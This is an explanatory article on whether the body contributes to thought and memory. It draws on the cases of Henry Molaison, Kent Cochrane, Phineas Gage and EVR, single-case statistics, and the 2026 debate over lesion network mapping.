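# Does the Body Contribute to Thought and Memory? Evidence from Brain Damage, Blindness, Limb Loss and Spinal Injury

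## What the loss of a brain region or a body part can show

Neuropsychology studies how brain damage changes what people can remember, understand and do. Its evidence comes from people in whom a stroke, accident, operation or disease destroyed some brain tissue and left the rest working. A smaller field studies people who have a healthy brain but have lost a limb, their sight, or all feeling below the neck. Psychologists and philosophers use both kinds of case to ask whether people think and remember with the brain alone or also with other parts of the body.

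An adult who loses an arm usually still knows what a hammer is and remembers the summer spent building a shed. Someone who loses the inner part of both temporal lobes, which lie at the sides of the brain near the ears, can keep every limb and sense yet form no lasting memory of new events, as happened to the American patient Henry Molaison after surgery in 1953. This contrast does not by itself show that the brain does the thinking and the arm only moved as directed, because a person who loses an arm at forty learned about hammers with two arms and still has the brain tissue that once moved the missing one. How much such a case can show depends on which contribution of the arm is being tested.

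### The body itself and the brain's representation of it

Many of the theories at stake belong to embodied cognition, a family of views on which thinking depends on bodily sensing and acting. Their defenders define "body" differently. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* refers to the agent's body "other than the brain", whereas Gallagher, in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, counts both neural and non-neural processes as bodily. The narrower sense is the useful one for comparing injuries. It defines the body as everything in a person outside the brain: limbs, sense organs, inner organs, and the nerves and spinal cord that link them to the brain. In the wider sense, a stroke is also a bodily injury, so brain injuries can't be contrasted with bodily ones.

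The brain also represents the body. Motor cortex has separate regions for the mouth, hand and leg, and other systems register touch, pain, temperature and itch. In *The Bodily Formats Approach to Embodied Cognition*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman criticizes writers on embodiment for shifting between two theses, one about the body itself and one about these representations. He defends the second, which holds that thinking is embodied if it reuses a system that the brain originally had for representing the body from the inside. This may happen when leg regions of motor cortex become active in someone reading the word "kick".

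An amputation removes the leg but leaves the leg's region of cortex in place, so an amputee who fully understands "kick" is a problem for the thesis about the body itself but hardly any problem for Goldman's. The reverse holds for a patient who fully understands "kick" after a stroke in the leg's region of motor cortex. Bodily losses also differ from one another. Moro, Scandola and Aglioti (2022), in *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us about...*, point out that an amputation visibly changes the body's shape, so any change in an amputee's thinking might come from seeing the altered body. A spinal cord injury interrupts signals between the brain and the body without changing the body's shape.

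### Four claims about what the body does

Hands could matter to the concept of grasping in four ways. First, a person might need hands to acquire the concept. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson defended a claim of this sort. According to the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they held that people get the concept *up* from moving about in a body that stands erect, and that a spherical creature could not form some human concepts at all. An objection in the entry is that there are no such creatures to test. Second, a person might need hands to keep the concept, which would decay once the hands were gone. A third, more modest claim is that the concept survives the loss of the hands, but the person uses it more slowly or less accurately. The fourth and boldest claim is that the hands, or the signals running to and from them, are part of thinking about grasping,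 as a wheel is part of a bicycle.

Philosophers call this last claim constitution and contrast it with a merely causal role. For example, a brain without a blood supply stops thinking within seconds, yet hardly anyone would call the heart part of a memory. A drop in performance after an injury therefore cannot establish constitution by itself, since the injury may have damaged something that thought depends on but that is not part of it. An injury that has no effect counts against constitution, at least for the thought in question.

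Researchers also have to test these claims in different groups of people. They can learn whether a limb or a sense is needed to acquire a concept only from people who have lacked it since birth or soon after. Adults who lose one can show whether it is needed to keep the concept or use it well.

### What the rival theories predict

The glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* (2024) defines embodied cognition, in its current sense, as the view that concepts consist only of sensory and motor features, which the brain stores and processes in its sensory and motor regions. It uses "grounded cognition" for the milder view that concepts contain such features, often alongside more abstract ones. Together, the two definitions received 93% endorsement. Other writers call both views "embodied" and distinguish strong and weak versions.

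Most of these theories rely on simulation, the idea that when a person thinks of a lake, the brain partly re-creates the seeing, hearing and moving that went with actual lakes. On the strong view, this activity is the thought. *Concepts, Control, and Context* (2018) describes the most strongly embodied theories as making little distinction between having an experience and knowing what one learned from it. On the weak view, simulation helps, but thinking also depends partly on something more abstract.

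The psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza set out the disembodied view in 2008. It treats concepts as abstract symbols separate from sensory and motor information. On this view, activity in the brain's leg region when someone reads "kick" is a by-product that spreads there after the reader has retrieved the meaning. Mahon and Caramazza also proposed a compromise, "grounding by interaction". Ostarek and Bottini (2021) explain in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* that, under this compromise, a concept cut off from the senses would survive but might be isolated or impoverished.

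| What the person loses | Strong embodied view | Weak embodied view | Disembodied view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue outside sensory and motor areas | Concepts largely survive | Concepts may go | Concepts may go |
| Sensory or motor brain tissue | Matching concepts go | Matching concepts become slower or poorer | Concepts survive |
| A limb, sight or feeling, in adulthood | Matching concepts fade, unless the brain can still simulate | Small changes on some tasks | Concepts survive |
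| A limb or a sense, from birth | Concepts that only it can supply never form | Concepts form by other routes, with gaps | Concepts form wherever language or other senses supply the facts |

Bodily loss in adulthood does the least to distinguish between the theories, because the strong view's prediction contains an "unless" clause. A theorist who holds that thinking is simulation in the brain can accept that an amputee's concepts stay the same. Only a theorist who holds that the limb itself is part of the thinking has to predict a conceptual loss.

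The review *Controversies over the mechanisms underlying the crucial role of the left fronto-parietal...* (2013) observed that support for strong embodiment generally came from scans of healthy people, and the evidence against it from patients with brain damage. A scan identifies regions that take part in a task, whether or not the task needs them, while a lesion (an area of damaged or removed tissue) can show that the task does need them. In *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) caution that damage to a particular region can be enough to impair memory without being involved in every case of memory loss. Lesions in quite different places can cause amnesia, but when researchers compared these lesions with maps of connections in healthy brains, they found that the lesions fell within one network.

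### Dissociations, and what they leave open

When a patient fails one task and passes another, neuropsychologists call this a dissociation. It suggests that the tasks draw on different abilities, but the failed task may simply have been harder. In a double dissociation, one patient loses ability A and keeps B, while another loses B and keeps A, so difficulty cannot explain both results. *Grounded understanding of abstract concepts* (2017) describes a double dissociation that defenders of the disembodied view cite. Some patients cannot recognise animate things and others cannot recognise inanimate ones, whichever sense they use, so a fault in one sense cannot be the explanation.

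Even a double dissociation can be interpreted in more than one way. After brain damage, some patients see colours normally but no longer know what colours things usually have, while others know the colours but cannot see them properly. This pattern suggests separate systems for seeing colour and knowing about it, but Ostarek and Bottini describe two other explanations. A patient who answers that grass is green may be completing a familiar pair of words without using any knowledge of the colour. Or a single colour region may serve both abilities, but receive signals from the eyes by one path and signals from memory by another. Damage to either path would then impair one ability and spare the other.

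Their paper also separates two meanings of "the body matters" in an experiment. Simulation is strictly necessary if thinking with concepts is impossible without it. It is functionally relevant if people do measurably worse when they fail to simulate properly. It may also be neither. One person who understands an action they have never been able to perform is enough to refute the claim that *motor* simulation is strictly necessary. But such a case does not rule out that motor simulation is functionally relevant, or that the person relies on another kind of simulation, such as a visual one. Ostarek and Bottini therefore recommend testing concepts such as colour, which people can experience directly through one sense only.

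Researchers also weigh inborn and acquired losses differently. A person born without a limb or a sense has had a lifetime to gain the same knowledge in another way. An adult with damage to the sensory or motor cortex has had less opportunity to do so, but such damage is seldom confined to those areas. Many studies reported that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, have particular trouble with action words. But many of these studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in more than their connection with action, and a recent study with tightly controlled wording found no such deficit.

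### Comparing one patient with a few controls

Patients with exactly the right injury are rare, so researchers often have one patient and a small group of healthy controls. The usual comparison is a test that the psychologists John Crawford and David Howell published in 1998. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, a guide to software for such comparisons, give the formula:

t = (patient score − control mean) / (control SD × √((n + 1)/n))

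Here n is the number of controls and SD is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose a patient scores 20 on a memory test, and 16 healthy controls average 30 with a standard deviation of 4. Then t is −10 divided by 4 × √(17/16), or about −2.43, with 15 degrees of freedom, which means about 1.4% of healthy people would score lower than this patient. An ordinary z score, which treats the 16 controls as if they were the whole healthy population, is −2.5, which gives 0.6%. The z score exaggerates how unusual the patient's score is because small samples tend to underestimate the true spread.

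The method assumes that healthy people's scores follow a bell curve. On an easy task, nearly every control gets full marks, so their scores barely vary and a trivial slip can look like a deficit. Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, left out the most skewed tasks for this reason, along with any on which the controls' scores did not vary at all.

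When a study finds that an ability survived, a missed deficit is a bigger concern than a false alarm. With 16 controls and the conventional 5% threshold, a two-tailed test, which checks for both unusually high and unusually low scores, flags a patient only if their score is more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean. In the invented example, a score of 21 or lower would count as a deficit. A patient who scored 22 would count as normal, despite doing worse than roughly 96% of healthy people. Researchers looking for a deficit more often use a one-tailed test, which checks only for low scores and puts the cut-off at about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean.

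Even the one-tailed test misses many deficits. Suppose an injury lowers everyone's score by two standard deviations, or 8 points in the example. Someone who used to score 35 now scores 27, which looks ordinary. According to the *singcar vignette*, the same guide's documentation, a one-tailed test with 16 controls detects a deficit of this size 58% of the time. By the same calculation, the two-tailed test detects it about 44% of the time, and even the one-tailed test misses about three in four injuries that lower scores by one standard deviation. Recruiting more controls hardly helps, because it makes the estimate of the healthy spread more precise but doesn't reduce the spread itself. With an unlimited number of controls, the 58% would rise only to about 64%.

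Claims of dissociation have the same weakness. Under the two-tailed rule, a patient who scores 2.3 standard deviations below the mean on one task and 2.1 below on another has one deficit and one "preserved" ability, even though the scores differ by only 0.2 standard deviations. A convincing dissociation needs a separate test of whether the difference between the two scores is abnormally large. Rittmo and McIntosh would also want each ability tested with several tasks, on more than one occasion.

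All this matters more for the loss of a body part than for the loss of a brain region. If a man cannot remember meeting his doctor, his memory problem is obvious without a statistical test. The effects that weak embodiment predicts are much smaller. In one experiment that Ostarek and Bottini cite, 205 healthy people judged whether words named animate things while also doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The visual task interfered more with words for things that people had more visual experience of. An effect of that kind could easily be present in an amputee or a blind person whose scores all fall within the normal range.

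## Henry Molaison: memory after removal of the inner temporal lobes

Henry Molaison was born in Connecticut in 1926 and began having minor seizures at ten and major ones at sixteen. By 27 he could no longer work, even on high doses of medication. On 1 September 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville tried to cure the epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes. He removed much of each hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the lobe, along with most of the amygdala in front of it. He also removed most of the entorhinal cortex, which carries signals from the rest of the cortex to the hippocampus. Molaison had fewer seizures afterwards, but for the remaining 55 years of his life he had anterograde amnesia, an inability to form lasting new memories.

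Molaison could forget a conversation, and the person he was talking to, in about half a minute. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner published his case under the initials H.M. in 1957. Researchers later told him that he was well known in their field, but he could not remember that either.

His intelligence stayed normal, and he could repeat a string of digits as well as healthy people. Allen (2018) notes in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* that this held only if the string fitted within his normal span and nothing distracted him. He remembered the words and facts he had learned before 1953 well enough to fill in crosswords in old age, and he could still talk about his childhood.

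He could also learn some new facts. He linked the name of Jonas Salk, whose polio vaccine came into general use only after the operation, to what he already knew about polio. He could also draw a detailed floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after the surgery. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, suggested that spared tissue near the hippocampus had let him build up this map as he walked from room to room every day. If so, moving through the house helped him learn its layout, but his brain still had to store it.

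### Learning to draw in a mirror

Molaison's best-known success came in an experiment that Milner reported in the early 1960s. She asked him to trace a star by drawing a line in the narrow gap between its two outlines. He could see the paper and his pencil only in a mirror, which makes the hand seem to go the wrong way. He did this ten times a day for three days. On the first attempt he strayed outside the lines about 30 times, as most beginners do. He made about 20 errors on the second attempt, 12 on the third and five or six on the tenth. He did better still on the second day, and by the third he made almost no errors, even though he had no memory of having done the task before.

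Psychologists call this kind of memory procedural, meaning knowledge of how to do something rather than knowledge that something happened. Molaison also improved on other motor tasks that Corkin gave him, and Allen reports that procedural learning generally survives in amnesic patients with temporal lobe damage.

Molaison's case shows that a person can acquire a motor skill without most of the tissue that Scoville removed. It can't show by itself whether the skill was in his hand, as the everyday phrase "muscle memory" suggests, because he had the same healthy hand for the things he learned and the things he forgot.

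Other evidence is more direct. Healthy people who practise mirror drawing with one hand also improve with the other, so the first hand's muscles cannot hold all of what they learned. Brain damage can also make skills harder to learn. Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder, destroys cells in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. In 1997 John Gabrieli and colleagues found that people in the early stages of the disease learned mirror tracing normally but were poor at learning to keep a stylus on a rotating target. Mirror drawing seems to rely more on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, since people with a degenerating cerebellum tend to learn such tasks badly. Molaison's case is hard to interpret here too, because scans in the 1990s showed that his own cerebellum had shrunk, probably because of his epilepsy drugs. However, those scans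 were taken decades after he learned to trace the star.

The nervous system outside the brain can also retain effects of training. In 1989 Jonathan Wolpaw and Chong Lee trained monkeys to strengthen or weaken a simple reflex in one leg, then anaesthetised them and cut the spinal cord off from the brain. The difference between the trained and untrained legs persisted for days. But a change in the strength of a reflex is much simpler than the ability to steer a pencil round a star, and no comparable result exists for remembering an event.

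### What the autopsy corrected

About half of Molaison's hippocampal tissue survived the surgery, although for decades researchers treated him as a nearly pure case of hippocampal loss. Scoville believed he had removed about the front two thirds of each hippocampus, and many assumed that whatever remained did nothing. After Molaison died in 2008, Jacopo Annese and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, cut his frozen brain into 2,401 slices and built a three-dimensional model from them. Their results, published in 2014, revealed the extent of the surviving tissue and a separate lesion in the left frontal lobe, above the eye socket. Scoville may have caused this lesion when he lifted the lobe to reach the tissue behind it.

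The surviving half of Molaison's hippocampus may have barely functioned, because the operation had destroyed most of the entorhinal cortex that supplied its input. But his amnesia cannot be attributed to the hippocampus alone. Patients with more limited damage provide better evidence of the hippocampus's role. Allen describes a study of 29 people whose injuries lay mostly within the hippocampus. They had more trouble recalling material than recognising it, and those with a smaller hippocampus recalled less. However, other research groups have found that such patients are also poor at recognition.

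### Kent Cochrane: facts without events

Kent Cochrane, a Canadian known in the literature as K.C., had a motorcycle accident in October 1981, when he was 30. It destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and damaged other parts of his brain. Afterwards he could still explain the difference between a stalactite and a stalagmite, and he still knew the mathematics, history and science he had learned. But he could not remember living through any event of his life, including his brother's death. He also could not tell researchers what he would be doing later that day or in a year's time.

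The psychologist Endel Tulving, who studied Cochrane, had earlier distinguished memory of particular events in one's own past (episodic memory) from memory of facts, words and concepts (semantic memory). Cochrane had lost his episodic memory but kept much of his semantic memory, and he could slowly add to it. Researchers taught him 64 three-word sentences over many sessions, and a year later he could supply the missing last word of 25 of them, though he did not remember the lessons. He also learned some computer commands, but he could not explain what they meant, and he failed when the wording changed slightly.

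Repetition probably makes facts easier to remember than events, since people meet the same fact hundreds of times and an event happens only once. But it is hard to see how repetition could explain why Cochrane lost his memory of every event in thirty years, including some he must have gone over again and again. It also doesn't explain semantic dementia, a disease in which people lose concepts but often remember recent events, roughly the reverse of Cochrane's condition.

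Because of this separation, a person can know what a hammer is without remembering ever having held one, so the concept can't consist of memories of particular occasions of hammering. This doesn't rule out the strong embodied view of concepts, since its defenders can say that the brain has extracted the look, feel and movement of hammering from many occasions and stored them outside the hippocampus.

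People with developmental amnesia suffered hippocampal damage at birth or in infancy, so they had to acquire nearly all their general knowledge with poor memory for events. According to Allen, they do acquire it, though laboratory studies suggest they learn more slowly. Patients who become amnesic as adults often learn very few facts about later news or newly famous people, and researchers still disagree about how much new general knowledge they can gain.

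### Why the older memories survived

Molaison also had retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. He had lost most memories from the one or two years before the operation and some from up to eleven years before it, but he could still describe his childhood. The psychologist Théodule Ribot had noticed in the nineteenth century that amnesia affects recent memories more than older ones.

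The usual explanation is consolidation, the process by which a new memory becomes stable. A memory of a dinner includes faces, voices and the taste of the food, which different areas of the cortex process. On the standard account, the hippocampus at first links these areas. When the person remembers the dinner, the same areas become active together, and over months or years direct connections form between them. After that, the person can recall the dinner without the hippocampus. An operation in 1953 would therefore disrupt memories from 1952 much more than those from 1935.

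Cochrane is a problem for this account, because he could not relive even his childhood. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed in 1997 that vivid memory of an event always depends on the hippocampus, however old the memory. In their view, consolidation produces something closer to a story or a fact about oneself. Later tests of Molaison fitted this idea. In 2005 Sarah Steinvorth, Brian Levine and Corkin reported that he could give the outline of events from his youth but hardly any of the detail that makes people feel back in the scene.

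Defenders of the standard account reply that Cochrane had damage well beyond the hippocampus, and that some patients with smaller lesions describe their early lives in normal detail. Both sides agree that long-held knowledge can survive the loss of the hippocampus, but they disagree about whether memory of an event as it was experienced can.

### Destroyed, or only out of reach?

A patient may fail to recall something because the brain never stored it, because the brain stored the memory and then lost it, or because the memory is still there but the patient can't retrieve it. These failures look the same to an observer. Molaison's case hinted at the third possibility, since he could name some people who had become famous after his operation if the tester gave him the first sounds of the name.

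Experiments on rodents have separated the possibilities more clearly. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used mice in which they could label the brain cells active during a chosen period with a protein that made the cells respond to blue light. The team gave each mouse a foot shock in a particular box and labelled the hippocampal cells active at the time. Straight afterwards, they gave some of the mice a drug that normally prevents lasting memories from forming by stopping cells from making new proteins.

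The next day, untreated mice froze in fear when they returned to the box. The drugged mice hardly froze, which would ordinarily suggest they had forgotten. The team then put them in a different, harmless box and shone blue light on the labelled cells. The drugged mice now froze about as much as the untreated ones.

Ryan and colleagues also found that, in the drugged mice, the connections onto the labelled cells had not strengthened as they normally do after learning, but the labelled cells remained preferentially connected to one another. The team suggested that the pattern of connections holds the memory, while strengthening lets an ordinary cue, such as the sight of the box, bring it back. In 2016 members of the same laboratory found a similar result in mice with a condition resembling early Alzheimer's disease. After repeated stimulation of the right cells, those mice could recall the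 shock for a time without any light.

These mice still had the cells that were active when they learned. Molaison had lost much of the corresponding tissue, and nobody knows whether fragments of his memories from 1952 remained in his cortex with nothing left to connect them. Still, the experiments change what we can conclude from brain damage. Amnesia after damage to a region shows that the person needed the region to store or recall memories, but the memories themselves may have been elsewhere. This matters when philosophers use amnesia to argue about where the mind is.

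### Do lesions that cause amnesia share one circuit?

Damage far from the hippocampus can also cause amnesia. Lesions of the thalamus, a relay structure in the middle of the brain, often do so, and so can damage to the visual cortex. Ferguson, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *A human memory circuit derived from brain lesions causing amnesia*, collected 53 published cases of severe amnesia after a stroke and asked what the scattered lesions had in common. They used lesion network mapping, a method that dates from 2015. It has three steps:

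1. Researchers trace each patient's lesion onto a standard template of the brain.
2. They turn to brain scans of about 1,000 healthy people lying at rest. In each scan they measure how closely activity at the site of the lesion rises and falls with activity everywhere else. Averaging over the healthy people gives one map per lesion, which shows what the damaged spot is normally connected to.
3. They lay the maps for all the patients on top of one another and look for places connected to most of the lesions.

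The analysis did not use the patients' own brain connections. Ferguson and colleagues found that 51 of the 53 lesions were connected to one spot where the hippocampus meets the retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, although only 10 lesions touched that spot. They concluded that amnesia results from damage to one connected circuit with this spot as its hub. They argued that the other two patients probably did not have true amnesia, since one had a severe language problem and the other had trouble with attention.

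They also tested the circuit in two other groups of patients. Among 97 stroke patients, those whose lesions overlapped more with the circuit had worse memory scores, with a correlation of −0.36 for spatial memory and −0.21 for verbal memory. Among 176 people with penetrating head wounds, the correlation between overlap and memory for events from around the time of the injury was −0.34. Squaring these correlations shows that overlap accounts for about 13%, 4% and 12% of the differences between patients, so most of the variation had other causes.

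In January 2026 van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026), argued that the method itself produces much of what it appears to discover. They showed that the whole procedure reduces to a short formula:

map = sum of the rows of (M × C)

C is a table of the connections between every pair of regions in the healthy brain, with one row for each region. M records which regions each patient's lesion covers. Multiplying the two picks out the rows of C that match the lesions, and the last step adds them. Since every study uses nearly the same C, lesions scattered widely enough will give roughly the total of all its rows, whatever symptom the patients had.

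An invented brain with four regions shows why. Region A is a hub, connected to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, while B, C and D are connected to one another with a strength of 0.1. One group of patients has lesions in B and C, so the strengths of A's connections to the lesioned regions add up to 1.2, and D's add up to 0.2. Another group, with a different symptom, has lesions in C and D, so A's total is again 1.2, and B's is 0.2. Region A appears to be the shared centre of both conditions only because it is well connected.

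Real maps showed a similar pattern. Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 published maps and found that 78 significantly resembled the row totals of C. They also took a study of patients who felt they had lost control of their actions and replaced the patients' lesions with lesions at random locations. The typical new map had a correlation of 0.84 with the original.

The amnesia map is less clear-cut. It correlated at 0.80 with a published map for psychosis, which is hard to reconcile with a circuit specific to memory. But its correlation with the row totals was only 0.12, probably because about half of the lesions lay in the thalamus. The map mostly reflected the connections of the lesion sites. The critique also weakens one of the original checks, in which Ferguson and colleagues split their lesions into two random halves and obtained almost identical maps. Two random halves of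 any large set of lesions are likely to agree if both use the same table.

The psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi and the neurologist Michael Fox, both at Harvard Medical School, defended the method, which Fox helped to develop. Fox was also a co-author of the amnesia study. In *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (2026) reports that they said they already knew about the overlap and had been correcting for it with specificity tests. These tests compare the map for one symptom with maps from lesions that cause other symptoms. Siddiqi said that Van den Heuvel's team had skipped them. In February 2026 Siddiqi, Fox and colleagues posted a re-analysis of their own data and concluded that the maps do differ by condition. Fox conceded that they had never published a clear guide to the procedure.

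Van den Heuvel does not accept that extra testing can fix a method that takes every network from one table. His paper also argues that the usual specificity test is unreliable. A large mixture of other lesions yields roughly the row totals of C, so the test checks only whether a map differs from that average, and lesions that overlap even slightly will usually pass. In simulations, 64% of lesion sets with very little overlap produced a "significant" result, as did 97% of sets with somewhat more overlap. His co-author Luca Cocchi told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, for its article *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, that the method is "probably not salvageable". František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who was not involved in the study, thought that the small differences between maps might still contain useful information.

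A stricter test has since supported the amnesia map. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each lesion to random places in the brain 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions. They kept only the regions that the real lesions were connected to more consistently than the shuffled ones. For 43 of the amnesia lesions, the hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, passed this test. No regions passed for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or for artificial lesions. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also run shuffling tests, and about nine in ten of the 78 maps they could test failed. The two teams may therefore agree about many of the published networks, even though they disagree about the method.

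In April 2026 Siddiqi and Fox were still waiting for a formal response from their critics, which they hoped would be published alongside their own paper. Researchers have continued to use lesion network mapping. In *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Hirabayashi (2026) uses the maps to identify candidates for brain stimulation, to be tested first in animals because correlated activity cannot show which connection produces a symptom. The amnesia lesions probably have more in common than expected by chance, but it is still unproven that they cause amnesia by disturbing a single hub. Molaison's case does not depend on that question, since his amnesia followed Scoville's removal of the tissue itself.

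## Phineas Gage and later patients: personality after frontal brain damage

Damage to the front of the brain can change how a person behaves while leaving memory and intelligence largely intact, roughly the reverse of what happened to Molaison. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old foreman who was blasting rock for a railway near Cavendish, Vermont. On 13 September 1848, a charge went off early and drove his tamping iron, a pointed rod about 1.1 metres long and weighing 6 kilograms, up through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. Gage spoke within a few minutes, rode to his hotel sitting up in an ox cart, and then climbed a long flight of stairs with a little help.

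### What Harlow recorded

The local doctor, John Harlow, published two main accounts of the case, twenty years apart. The earlier one, *Passage of an Iron Rod through the Head*, covered the first ten weeks and mentioned Gage's mind only briefly. Four weeks after the accident, Gage's memory was as good as ever, but he misjudged sizes and sums of money, and he would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles he had picked up at work. Nine days later he was "very childish". Harlow said he would describe Gage's mental state in a later paper.

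Harlow's *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* appeared in 1868, after Gage's death. It reports that Gage asked for his old job back in the spring of 1849. His employers had considered him their most capable foreman, but they refused because his mind had changed so much. Friends said he was "no longer Gage". Harlow described him as fitful, profane, impatient with advice, and prone to making plans he soon dropped.

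The review *Economic and social values in the brain* cites the pebbles as a sign that Gage had trouble judging what things were worth. But he had been semi-comatose until about a week before that remark, and his wound was still infected. According to Harlow's later paper, five weeks after the remark Gage went to a shop, asked the prices and paid with his usual accuracy, though he didn't seem to care what things cost.

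The Harvard surgeon Henry Bigelow observed Gage in Boston for eight or nine weeks, starting in late 1849, and declared him recovered in body and mind. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, points out that Harlow was drawn to phrenology, which assigned every mental trait its own part of the brain, while Bigelow rejected the idea that mental functions have separate locations. Each doctor may therefore have seen in Gage what his theory led him to expect.

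### What later writers added, and how Gage lived

Later retellings describe Gage as a violent drunk who could not hold a job, drifted around fairgrounds and died penniless. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan spent years tracing the records and found no basis for this picture. In *Phineas Gage*, Macmillan (2008) notes that Harlow summarised the change in Gage in fewer than 200 words, and that the original sources do not mention any change in his sexual behaviour. Schleim checked 25 journal articles published between 1994 and 2020. Thirteen attributed psychopathy-like traits to Gage, such as lying, insulting people or violence, and only four said that he later found work and led a fairly stable life. *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas*, a case report from 2026, still lists violence among the effects of Gage's injury.

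Gage did exhibit himself for a time, including at Barnum's museum in New York. He then worked for about eighteen months at a livery stable in New Hampshire and drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years. On the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation* page, Macmillan reconstructs the driving job from an 1860 advertisement. The coach left Valparaíso at four in the morning for a 13-hour journey to Santiago. Before leaving, the driver had to see to the horses, load the luggage and collect the fares. Henry Trevitt, a doctor who knew Gage in Chile around 1858, said Gage had "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". Harlow's remark that Gage kept changing jobs refers only to his last months, after the epileptic seizures that killed him in 1860 had begun.

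Macmillan suggests that the fixed routine of driving a stagecoach helped Gage relearn self-control. He compares Gage with a woman who injured both frontal lobes at 17 and behaved without inhibition for ten years. She then began living with a man who wrote her a list of tasks to do in the same order every day. After two years she could look after herself and do the shopping, though she was still childish and had a poor memory. The comparison makes it plausible that Gage recovered, but Trevitt had not known him before the accident, and Trevitt's opinion survives in a single sentence that someone else wrote down.

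No one knows exactly which parts of Gage's brain were damaged, because there was no autopsy and researchers have had to work from his skull. Hanna Damasio and colleagues concluded in 1994 that the rod had damaged both frontal lobes, but they used another person's skull, adjusted to match Gage's measurements. In 2004, Peter Ratiu and Ion-Florin Talos scanned Gage's actual skull and placed the damage in the left frontal lobe, as Harlow had. The case is good evidence that Gage's behaviour changed for a while after a brain injury, but weak evidence about which part of the frontal lobes was responsible or how long the change lasted.

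### EVR: good test scores and ruinous choices

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a much better documented patient, known as EVR. He had been a successful accountant with a family and a record of sensible decisions. When he was 35, surgery to remove a tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised, and went bankrupt after investing in a dubious business. His long marriage ended, as did a brief second one, and he moved in with his parents. He also struggled with small choices. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he could take two hours or more to pick a restaurant.

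Yet EVR had normal or superior scores on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning. He also still knew how people ought to behave. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio gave him written social problems and moral dilemmas, and he answered them as well as healthy people did. So his bad decisions did not come from having lost the relevant concepts.

Researchers then looked for tests that such patients would fail. The best known is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. In the original version, each card from two decks pays $100, but penalties leave the player $250 worse off after ten cards. Cards from the other two decks pay only $50 each, but smaller penalties leave the player $250 better off after ten cards. Healthy people gradually move to the better decks and begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. Patients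 with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and do not sweat beforehand. Damasio took these results as support for his somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions help guide decisions. People with spinal cord injuries can help test this idea.

Damage higher up on the outer side of the frontal lobes also lowers scores on the task, probably because it impairs planning and attention in general. But Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 patients in which low scores were most strongly associated with ventromedial damage.

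### Asking relatives what changed

Patients with frontal damage often have little insight into how they have changed, so researchers ask people who knew them before the injury. The usual questionnaire is the Iowa Scales of Personality Change. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* explains that a close relative rates the patient on 30 characteristics, once as they were before the injury and once as they are now. Each rating runs from 1 to 7, with 3 as the level of a typical adult. Twenty-six of the characteristics, such as insight and control of behaviour, tend to change after ventromedial damage. The other four, including vanity and frugality, serve as a check, because a relative who reports large changes in those as well may be remembering the past as better than it was.

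Using this method, Joseph Barrash and colleagues found that patients with ventromedial damage on both sides had typically become emotionally flat, irritable, socially inappropriate and poor at making decisions. The comparison patients had damage elsewhere in the brain, so a serious neurological illness alone could not explain the pattern.

Some patients' personalities improve after brain damage. Marcie King, Daniel Tranel and colleagues studied 97 people who had had a stroke, a tumour operation or a similar event. Relatives or friends reported that 22 of them had changed for the better in at least one aspect of personality. Improvement was most consistently associated with damage at the very front of the frontal lobes and in part of the right frontal lobe. Those who improved had tended to be more difficult beforehand, which suggests that the damage may have muted strong emotions that were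 causing trouble.

Estimates of how common personality change is after head injury depend heavily on who judges the change and how they define it. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (Burns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 studies of people with head injuries of all kinds, not only frontal ones. Seventeen gave usable figures for how many patients had changed. Nine used a broad definition, often relying on relatives' reports, and eight counted only patients with a diagnosed personality disorder.

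| Estimate | Broad personality change | Diagnosed disorder |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 68.1% | 28.4% |
| Without one outlying study | 73.7% | 32.5% |
| Adjusted for the quality of the studies | 51.2% | 29.5% |
| Adjusted for small studies that probably went unpublished | 42.5% | No sign that any were missing |

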